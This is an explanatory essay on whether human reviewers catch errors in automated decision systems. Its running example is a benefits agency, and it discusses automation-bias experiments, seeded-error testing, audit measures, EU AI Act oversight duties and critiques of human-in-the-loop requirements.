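Early support came from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an online experiment in which 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, those who saw the suggestion at once chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with an extra step.

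The extra steps didn't raise overall accuracy, presumably because participants also rejected more good suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people with an extra step found the right ingredient 27% of the time, still far below the 49% for people who had no AI. Participants found the designs with an extra step more complex. People who enjoy hard thinking tended to benefit more from them. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between answering first and the other two steps, so their results are better evidence for making people pause than for having them answer first in particular.

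Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues found much less favourable results in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026). They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer first. The others classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their classification.

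Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, physicians who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The unaided first answers had not become less accurate, so the physicians who judged first must have abandoned many correct answers after seeing the AI's. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes.

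The study has several limits. Of the 48 "physicians", 18 were final-year medical students. All participants did the blocks in the same order, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so they can't separate the effect of the bad advice from that of the mismatch. Participants couldn't examine a patient, and the accuracy of real systems rarely falls to zero. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of about −2 to 27 points for the gap in the last block, so judging first may have done no harm.

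Judging first can stop the software's answer from influencing an officer's first impression, but the result suggests that it can't stop the officer from giving way afterwards. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that their participants doubted themselves more than the AI. Other evidence is mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric violence-risk decisions.

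The benefits agency could therefore lock the officer's first answer and send disagreements with the software to a colleague, though these experiments didn't test that version. An officer who judges first has to do the whole job, which at ten minutes a claim would take about three times the hours that the four officers have. The agency could limit this to the 1,500 claims that the software recommends refusing, but officers would then know the recommendation for every claim they received. Mixing in 500 claims that the software recommends approving, much as DWP mixes in a control group, would hide the recommendation and bring the total to about 333 hours.

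### Explanations that people can check

An explanation should help a reviewer spot faulty reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the form of an AI's answer matters. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three each got a different form of answer from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

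| What the radiologists saw | How often the model's (first) diagnosis was right | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points higher, possibly by chance |
| List of five | 65% | 63–80% | 2.5 points higher, possibly by chance |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points higher (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) |

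The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the list followed wrong diagnoses at least twice as often as the others, even though the list looks like good medical practice, since doctors are taught to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete, so people stop looking for a sixth.

The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. Their data support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning, and part of their advantage came from the model being right more often when it reasoned in steps. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant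 effect. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists.

*AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. "Income above limit" doesn't meet that condition, because an officer can check it only by working out the income again. An explanation such as "January €1,000, February €0, March €2,000; we counted March" does, because anyone can see that February had no income. It would cost the agency almost nothing, since the software could fetch the figures with the tax record.

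### Reasons, time and a second reviewer

Officers would have less incentive to accept a recommendation if they were asked for a reason when they accept one as well as when they override one. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from the flight simulations in which people accountable for accuracy showed less automation bias. The EDPS's list of what operators should learn mentions explanations only for rejected outputs, which would keep the imbalance between accepting and overriding.

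Writing a reason for every accepted recommendation, at one minute each, would take over 160 hours a month, more than a quarter of the officers' time, and officers would soon paste in the same sentence. The agency would do better to ask for reasons on a random 5% of acceptances and on every refusal, and to require the officer to name the document that decides the case, since naming a specific payslip is harder to fake than writing "checked, agree".

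Workload limits are simple, but they force a choice that managers may prefer to avoid. At ten minutes a claim, the agency's four officers can review 3,360 claims a month, so the agency has to hire more officers or decide openly which claims nobody will review. More time also doesn't guarantee better review, as the trial in Pakistan showed.

A second reviewer may catch what the first one misses. The EDPS describes two versions of this *four-eyes principle*. In the sequential version, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. In the parallel version, each person decides without knowing the other's answer, so neither can simply follow the other. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments on searching for rare objects have had mixed results on whether a second searcher helps, and that using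 one may be too expensive in practice.

Adding a second reviewer can even reduce the benefit of review. Suppose each officer catches 30% of the agency's 400 wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 1% of the 9,600 correct ones. One officer fixes 120 errors and adds 96, a net gain of 24. If two officers work independently and either can change the result, they fix 204 errors but add 191, so the net gain falls to 13 for twice the work. The agency could avoid this by letting the two officers only flag claims for a specialist to decide. The specialist would review roughly 395 claims, which takes about 66 hours at ten minutes each, and could discard most of the mistaken flags.

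Those sums assume that the two officers miss different errors. If neither screen shows monthly income, both will miss the cleaner's late wages.

### Training and rotation

The EDPS recommends that training include real examples of the system's failures and how to respond to them, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. It also wants operators to know which kind of error matters most in their work. Such training would be more specific than the general AI course taken by the physicians in Pakistan, who still did worse when the advice was flawed.

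In one of the errors planted in that trial, the AI suggested the wrong nerve disease and cited an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that the physicians had never received (Bihorac, 2026, *When you work with intelligent machines*). A course could teach people to check that each piece of evidence the software cites is in the file. Officers at the agency could spend an afternoon practising on twenty old claims that went wrong, including a few with late wages.

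Rotation serves different purposes for different staff. Airport screeners usually change position about every 20 minutes, which limits how long anyone stares at the X-ray screen. An officer who decides claims without the software one day a week keeps up the skill of deciding, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. The EDPS discusses rotation mainly for auditors and review panels, who may grow too close to the organisation they check. The case for rotating officers is based on evidence of skill loss, not on a trial of rotation. One day a week without the software takes up a fifth of an officer's reviewing time, though the agency gets decided claims in return.

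### What reviewers asked for

The psychologists and computer scientists who checked an AI system's grading in the workshops also designed screens for the job. Faas and colleagues identified four things the reviewers wanted: a clear idea of their role, insight into the AI's abilities and reasoning, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues and the AI. They combined these with a theory of what makes work satisfying and drew up twelve points for designers to consider, on topics such as variety, feedback, freedom to choose a method, and workload.

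Some of the participants' ideas are easy to copy. They sorted answers by the AI's confidence so that they could start with the least confident ones, and they added reminders to take breaks. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Another proposed a "Board of Shame" for odd answers, which would let twelve benefits officers discover that each had seen a few claims with an empty month.

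Other ideas would cause problems at the agency. Two groups left out the "accept" button so that reviewers wouldn't feel obliged to regrade every test. If the agency did the same for benefit refusals, those nobody opened would probably count as solely automated decisions. Sorting by confidence would put the cleaner's claim at the bottom of the list, because the software gave it a high confidence score. A friendly, human-like AI might make the work more pleasant, but Faas and colleagues warn that it may increase bias.

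The workshops had only 12 participants, aged 20 to 32, who drew their screens on paper. Nobody has shown that these screens would help people catch more errors. One participant, who set out to stop students from failing because of an AI mistake, found the work more rewarding than the rest of the group did. This suggests that telling officers to look for people wrongly refused might be better than telling them to "verify outputs".

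### Safeguards around the reviewer

Most of the EDPS report's safeguards concern the organisation. Reviewers need stable contracts, reasonable hours and the freedom to override the system without fear of consequences. If they miss an error, the organisation should investigate the alarms, procedures and workload that led to it instead of blaming the reviewers. On the technical side, the EDPS asks for clear screens and explainable decisions, and notes that for high-stakes decisions many scholars prefer models simple enough to understand.

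It also recommends regular external audits of both the software's accuracy and the reviewers' dependence on it. It adopts the legal scholar Johann Laux's idea of *institutionalised distrust*, under which an organisation plans for the possibility that its reviewers are biased or mistaken. The organisation would have to justify using the system, limit the terms and powers of those who oversee it, involve several people in oversight decisions, publish test results and answer to the courts. People affected by decisions should have easy ways to report errors and should hear what changed as a result.

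An experiment the EDPS cites shows why training reviewers isn't enough. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An officer whose managers want fewer payments may do the same, however well the screen is designed.

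The report offers little evidence on how much each safeguard improves decisions, and itself calls for standard ways to measure oversight.

### Why a 3% override rate says so little

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but very different kinds of review can produce the same rate. Each of the two agencies below handles 10,000 claims, and its officers change 300 recommendations.

| | Good system, diligent officers | Bad system, neglectful officers |
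|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 300 | 2,000 |
| Errors the officers correct | 270 | 200 |
| Correct recommendations they change to wrong ones | 30 | 100 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Errors left after review | 60 | 1,900 |

The EDPS reports an audit finding with the same problem. Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, but that figure means little without the system's error rate. A sudden change in an override rate is still worth investigating, because something must have changed in the software, the claims or the officers.

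### Planting errors

An agency can measure the catch rate directly by placing known wrong outputs, called *seeded errors*, among real cases. Airports have done this for years with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. This is typically done to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the image was planted.

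*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. This is unusually good evidence that testing people with planted items can predict how well they do the real task.

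An individual screener's score became reasonably consistent only after about 100 planted images. Its reliability was then 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was noise. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for the screener. By the standard formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take roughly 170 images and reaching 0.9 would take roughly 390.

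The benefits agency can start with a much smaller test of its officers as a group. Suppose it plants 60 wrong recommendations in a month and the officers correct 18. The catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 43%. That rules out a claim that officers catch most errors, but the interval is too wide to show that a new screen has raised the rate from 30% to 35%. With 240 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would shrink to about 25% to 36%. If each of the four officers saw 15 of the original 60 errors and one officer caught 4, that officer's interval would be about 11% to 52%, so the agency shouldn't rank officers on these results.

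An average catch rate can also hide which kinds of error the officers miss. Suppose they caught 15 of 20 typing mistakes, 3 of 20 missing documents and none of 20 cases of late wages among the 60 errors. An agency that planted only typing mistakes could then report a catch rate of 75% without improving anything. The auditor, rather than the agency, should therefore choose the errors, preferably from successful appeals.

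Some planted cases must have correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who overrode everything would score 100%. The agency must also stop decisions on planted cases before they reach the payment system or a real claimant. Reviewing 60 planted claims at three minutes each takes only three hours, though preparing convincing ones will take longer.

Planted cases can fail as a test if they look fake. Buser and colleagues cite research in which airport screeners judged that about a third of planted images contained visible flaws and looked unrealistic. People may learn to recognise these flaws instead of the threat. Officers could likewise learn to spot planted claims if every planted claimant had a made-up address, or be more alert than usual if colleagues warned them that test claims had arrived. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives screeners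 more reason to learn such tricks.

Planting errors may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of pictures. Adding pictures that all contained a T, with feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the original pictures. The benefit seemed to come from targets appearing more common, and it mainly applied to targets that resembled the planted ones. An agency might welcome that effect, but its catch rate could fall once the planting stopped. Practice on late wages also might not help officers notice an undeclared job.

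A test should also count the officer's final decision. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). If officers behaved similarly, a survey asking whether they had doubts about a claim would make their review look much better than their final decisions would.

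An organisation shouldn't tell the public that human review works until it has evidence that its reviewers catch errors. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, argues that an organisation without such evidence doesn't have a human in the loop at all. This goes too far, since reviewers can do good work that nobody has measured. For AI companies, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a hidden security hole in an agent's code, and measuring the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. That would show whether people catch what the monitors miss, which matters more than how often both catch the same obvious flaw.

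### Checks on real cases

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. To find others, specialists can take a random sample of accepted recommendations and decide those cases again without seeing the software's answer or the officer's. Based on the agency's records, officers accept 9,804 recommendations a month, of which 300 are wrong. A sample of 300 accepted recommendations would turn up about nine errors, which suggests a monthly total of roughly 160 to 550.

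This check fails if the specialists use the same incomplete file, because they will miss the same late wages, so they need payslips or a call to the claimant. Managers can also influence the result by replacing awkward cases in the sample, so the auditor should select the cases. The EDPS adds that sampling usually finds harm only after it has happened, and may overlook errors that affect small groups. It recommends representative samples, with more checks where risk is high or confidence is low.

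Reviewing cases that the software hasn't flagged can help more than perfecting the review of flagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food benefits. When reviewers checked only the cases AI flagged and corrected every real error among them, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When reviewers also checked other cases, 24 met the target, even with only 60% of the real errors among the flagged cases corrected. These results depend on assumed error rates, but the reason for them is general, since reviewers can't correct errors in cases they never see.

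Time per case is easy to record but also easy to misread. Officers can inflate it by leaving a claim open during lunch. A median of three minutes could mean three minutes for every claim, or it could mean ten seconds for nearly half of them and ten minutes for the difficult ones, which might be sensible. The auditor should look at the time spent on claims that later proved wrong and compare it with the time a careful person needs to read the same file.

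The last check compares officers using the software with officers alone and the software alone. The agency assigns some claims at random to each, then has specialists establish the right answers. It should use the software-alone results only for the test and not send them to claimants. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The physicians in their study failed the first standard when the AI was good and the second when it was bad, so an agency could claim success either way by reporting only the more favorable comparison. The comparison with officers alone can also mislead if they are out of practice, because their weak unaided decisions make the combination look good.

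### What an auditor should ask the benefits agency for

The written record of who does what is the starting point. To find out whether the officers' review works, an auditor should also ask for:

1. The complete log for the last three months, so that the auditor can draw the samples.
2. Catch rates for planted errors, separately for each kind of error, with the number planted and the name of whoever chose them.
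3. The wrongful override rate, from correct recommendations planted alongside the wrong ones and from a fresh check of real overrides.
4. Blind second decisions on accepted recommendations, with refusals and approvals reported separately.
5. The results of officers alone, software alone and both together, using the current version of the software and the current threshold.
6. The hours available and the claims received in the busiest month, rather than the average one.
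7. Everything an officer must do after overriding and after accepting, including targets and any discipline. The auditor should ask officers about this in private.
8. The time from each wrong refusal to its correction, and the reasons for successful appeals.
9. The changes the agency made after its last test, and the catch rate or error rate at which it would suspend the software.

An auditor with only a day could take the cleaner's file, change the names and dates, and put twenty versions of it in the officers' queue. If the officers refuse all twenty without asking for a payslip, the agency should stop automatic refusal recommendations for such claims before it spends money on the other tests.

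## Requiring human oversight by law

The benefits agency could test its officers voluntarily, but some laws now require human oversight. Under the GDPR, a decision falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions if a reviewer is meaningfully involved. The EU's AI Act instead requires the provider and deployer of a high-risk system to arrange for people to oversee it, whether software or an officer makes the final decision.

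### What the provider must build

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so it covers the agency's scoring system. The current text of Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider selling to busy benefits offices can surely foresee that some officers will click "confirm" without reading.

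The provider can build safeguards into the system, such as a screen that shows income month by month. It can also specify safeguards for the agency to carry out, such as asking for payslips when the form and the tax record disagree. Either way, the provider must enable the overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What an overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the officer |
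|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the software reads a single month's income |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that "Refuse" may influence how they read the file |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that 78 measures resemblance to old claims, not the chance that this claimant is ineligible |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Approve the claim despite the recommendation |
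| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt a run of letters without losing anyone's payment |

The duty about automation bias is the weakest of the five. The physicians in Pakistan did worse when the AI's advice was wrong, despite their training. The duty also falls on the provider, who controls the interface but not the reviewers' workload or the penalties for overriding the AI. A provider might meet the requirement that reviewers "remain aware" by adding a warning label that doesn't affect their decisions.

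Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it.

Suppose a football ground uses cameras to recognise banned fans, and two people check each match, each wrongly confirming 20% of the false ones. Only 4% of false matches get past both checkers if their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 20% do if the same lookalikes fool both. Both checkers also start from the match that the software proposed.

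The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or deportation, so the exception may remove the second checker from some of the cases where a mistake is most serious.

### What the deployer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's own duties. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. It must also tell claimants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, which it didn't do in the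 cleaner's refusal letter.

Article 26 doesn't mention time, but "necessary support" could hardly exclude it. An officer who has authority and a training certificate but only 50 seconds per claim lacks the time the job requires. The agency might reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources. But that freedom is for carrying out the oversight measures the provider specified, so it is a weak defence of staffing levels that make those measures impossible.

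Neither article requires a person to review every case. A supervisor on the loop, who watches a dashboard and can stop the system, might satisfy the AI Act for some high-risk systems, though probably not for one that refuses people help with their rent. So an agency could comply with the AI Act and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR, which sets its own conditions for them.

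### When the duties start

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The AI Act originally had them start on 2 August 2026 for uses on its high-risk list and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed both dates.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
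| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A system counts as older if a company put it on the market before the date that would otherwise apply. This test applies to the model of the system rather than the individual copy, so a bank could buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and avoid the duties if someone had lawfully sold the same system before December 2027 and its design had not significantly changed.

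The agency's scoring system already exists, so the agency may have until 2030 to meet the duties. But if in 2028 the provider replaced the single month's income with a three-month average, that might count as a significant change and make the duties apply sooner. The transition period could give organisations a reason to leave a known fault uncorrected.

EU lawmakers justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

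Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much, but people who think it demands too little could make the same criticism of the delay, because postponing Article 14 doesn't clarify what effective oversight is.

The same regulation weakened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent, so the agency still can't assign untrained officers to that role.

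### Adding a reviewer doesn't make a system low-risk

Having a person approve each output does not exempt a provider from these duties, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Under the draft, a system's class depends on what it is for, which human approval does not change.

The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only minor tasks. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, a system must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The provider must document why the exemption applies. A tool that extracts details from job applicants' CVs can qualify, but not one that ranks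 the applicants.

Human involvement can therefore help show that a tool only does preparatory work, which leaves providers some room to describe their software as an assistant to a human decision-maker. But the exemption never covers profiling, and the agency's software evaluates people's circumstances to produce a score, so it would almost certainly remain high-risk even if a judge reviewed every claim.

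The provider also couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the software. Fetching a tax record, which may look like a clerical task, here supplies data for a score that influences the decision. The European Commission would assess the connected parts as one system, and would treat AI agents that work together in the same way. The Commission also notes that some automated decision-making systems don't meet the Act's definition of AI, so a fixed rule refusing everyone above €1,200 might fall outside the Act and still produce the same mistake as in the cleaner's case.

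The guidelines still appear to be a draft as of early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the point about human involvement seems unlikely to change, because it follows from the Act's focus on a system's intended purpose.

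### Canada and England

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a person to make the final decision only at its two higher impact levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. At the two lower levels, where the effects are usually reversible and short-lived, a federal department may let software decide without direct human involvement.

The Canadian rule is easier to apply than the EU one, because an auditor can quickly check whether a person made the decision. It is also easier to satisfy with a rubber stamp. The officer who refused the cleaner after 35 seconds formally made the final decision but hardly provided effective oversight. A supervisor who never decides a case but stops the software whenever it goes wrong might satisfy Article 14 but wouldn't satisfy Canada's rule for high-impact decisions.

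English public law has required officials to inform themselves since long before they could buy scoring software, though it has no special rule about overseeing AI. In the leading case, *Tameside* (1976), an education minister had ordered a council to go ahead with a school reorganisation. The House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it.

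The law firm Browne Jacobson applies this duty to councils that use AI. If a council can't explain where key inputs came from, whether they were relevant or how good they were, it may struggle to defend the decision in court. An English official who received the cleaner's score would therefore have to consider whether a single month's tax record was enough. Asking for payslips takes little effort, and the cleaner stood to lose her rent money, so refusing her without asking looks hard to justify.

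Under this duty, the authority decides how far to inquire, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. Officials don't have to understand the software's code or re-check every calculation. A court also can't intervene unless someone brings a case, which few claimants can afford. But the duty already applies to public decisions of every kind and doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses.

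A 2020 case about the separate duty to consider equality suggests how judges may treat the argument that a person checks the output. South Wales Police used facial recognition cameras to look for wanted people, and an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal held that this check was not enough to meet the duty, because the force had never satisfied itself that the software wasn't biased by race or sex. The judges pointed out that people also make mistakes in identification.

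How these older duties apply to AI is still partly unsettled. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has started a project on automated decisions in the public sector. According to Mondaq, the Commission accepts that basic questions remain unanswered, including when a public body may lawfully use automation to carry out a function that Parliament has given it.

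### Green's argument against oversight requirements

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to catch the software's mistakes and prevent unfair results.
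2. This protects the public only if those people can tell good outputs from bad ones and act on the difference.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, even with explanations or training.
4. So the policies give the public much less protection than they promise.
5. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes it easier for governments to adopt software that they couldn't defend on its own merits.
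6. It also directs blame at the person who oversees the software, and away from the officials who chose it and the company that built it.
7. So requiring oversight can legitimise flawed systems and make it harder to hold the right people responsible.

The third premise is strongest for reviewers who have little information beyond what the software used, like the participants in Green's own experiments. It is weaker for the child protection workers in Allegheny County, who had heard the call and could open the family's records. The premise therefore supports a rule against relying on unproven reviewers better than it supports giving up on reviewers altogether.

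The fifth premise is harder to test, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the promise of oversight. An American case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), shows how the reasoning can work in practice. A defendant objected that a judge had considered a risk score whose maker kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use such scores in sentencing, with written warnings about their limits, partly because judges kept the discretion to disagree with them. The court relied on that discretion without figures on how often judges recognised a wrong score.

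The conclusion also depends on what a government would do without the requirement. The requirement does harm if the government would abandon a flawed system once it could no longer promise human review. But if it would keep the system and dismiss the officers, claimants could end up worse off. This second outcome seems at least as likely for a benefits agency that handles 10,000 claims a month and has already installed the software. Green's argument therefore supports replacing oversight requirements with something stronger rather than simply repealing them.

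### The moral crumple zone

The premise about blame draws on *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person who had only limited control over an automated system may similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

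One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the two pilots at the controls had to fly by hand at night with unreliable speed readings. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recovered control. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

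The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming only pilot error leaves out how automation had shaped their situation. They had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because the autopilot normally flew the plane then, and they got control back at the most confusing moment. Bainbridge had described this problem 26 years earlier.

The agency's log could lead to a similar account of the cleaner's refusal. It records that Officer 3 opened the claim for 35 seconds and requested no payslips. It has no entry for the manager who gave four officers 10,000 claims, or for the designer who chose to use a single month's income. An investigator who read only the log would blame the officer. The officer had a real choice and is partly to blame, but disciplining the officer alone would leave the next claimant with late wages in the same position.

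The AI Act partly guards against this. Articles 14 and 26 place duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer, so a regulator would pursue the organisation. But the Act doesn't stop the agency from blaming Officer 3 internally or telling the newspapers that a member of staff failed to follow procedure.

### Justifying the system first

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. Before a public agency uses an algorithm, it would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval.

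The benefits agency would struggle to pass under Green's proposal, because its officers only reduce the total from 400 errors to 396. An ordinary oversight requirement lets the agency point to four officers with the power to override, but the proposal would require it to admit that they contribute almost nothing to accuracy. It could then add the monthly breakdown and test the officers again, show that the software is good enough without them, or keep deciding claims by hand.

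The proposal has its own weaknesses. Reviewers in a trial may be fresher and more careful than the same people after two years on the job, so approval before use can't replace testing afterwards. A small council can't afford a large experiment for every tool it buys. It could share evidence with other councils, but a result from one office may not hold in another with half the staff. The public review could also become a formality, with councillors approving a report they haven't read. Green's proposal is still an improvement because it moves the risk of rubber-stamping to where more people can see it, but it doesn't remove that risk.

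### Three replies

Defenders of oversight requirements reply that designers can make oversight work and test whether it does. Results so far are mixed, as the experiments on having people judge first showed. Green could accept this reply with little change to the proposal, which already calls for such evidence. They would still disagree about who bears the risk in the meantime. Green would keep the system out of use until the agency has evidence that oversight works, while an oversight requirement usually lets the agency start using the system and look for problems later.

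Another reply is that removing people also removes discretion and someone who can answer for the decision. An officer can pay the claimant who went €10 over the limit because of a funeral, and can explain to her why. Software that applies the limit can do neither unless someone foresaw her case. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants full automation, but Green doesn't want that and would more often have the agency do without the software. The reply also works only for officers who have enough time to use their discretion, so it doesn't apply to the officer with 35 seconds.

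The last reply is that Green's criticism fits older policies better than Article 14, which requires *effective* oversight rather than a person's mere presence. This wording helps because a regulator can argue that a powerless or overloaded officer fails the standard, which would be difficult under a rule that only required "a human in the loop". But Article 14 requires that people *can* effectively oversee the system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people. Neither explicitly says that those people must catch errors, or how many. Whether Green's criticism applies to the Act therefore depends on what regulators accept as proof of effective oversight.

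### What a regulator would have to prove

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. Checklists are cheap and hold everyone to the same standard, but the agency would pass most of them because it has an override button, a training course and four named officers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations asked about their oversight typically point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

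To show that oversight is ineffective, a regulator would need evidence of what the officers do with wrong outputs. It would also have to work out whether the provider or the deployer is at fault, because they have different duties. It could do this with a fairly small experiment, giving trained officers 40 claims with planted late wages and ten minutes for each, then giving similar officers 40 more at the agency's normal pace of about three minutes each.

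| Caught with ten minutes | Caught with three minutes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | 3 of 40 | The screen hides what officers need, which points to the provider and Article 14 |
| 32 of 40 | 8 of 40 | Officers lack time, which points to the agency and Article 26 |
| 32 of 40 | 30 of 40 | Oversight works for this kind of error |

The first result wouldn't by itself establish who is at fault. If the provider's instructions told the agency to obtain payslips and the agency never passed this on, the agency would be at fault. The experiment also can't detect officers who recognise an error but are afraid to override it, because they may behave differently when a regulator is watching. To find them, the regulator would need to speak to officers in private and compare what happened to those who overrode often and those who didn't.

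The regulator would then have to argue that the measured performance falls short of what the law requires. The Act sets no minimum catch rate. It requires only that oversight be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. Catching 8 of 40 might be acceptable for a tool that suggests library books and unacceptable for one that stops housing benefit. The case is much easier to make if a simple improvement was available. For example, a provider that could have displayed three monthly figures beside the score will find it hard to explain why it displayed one line of text.

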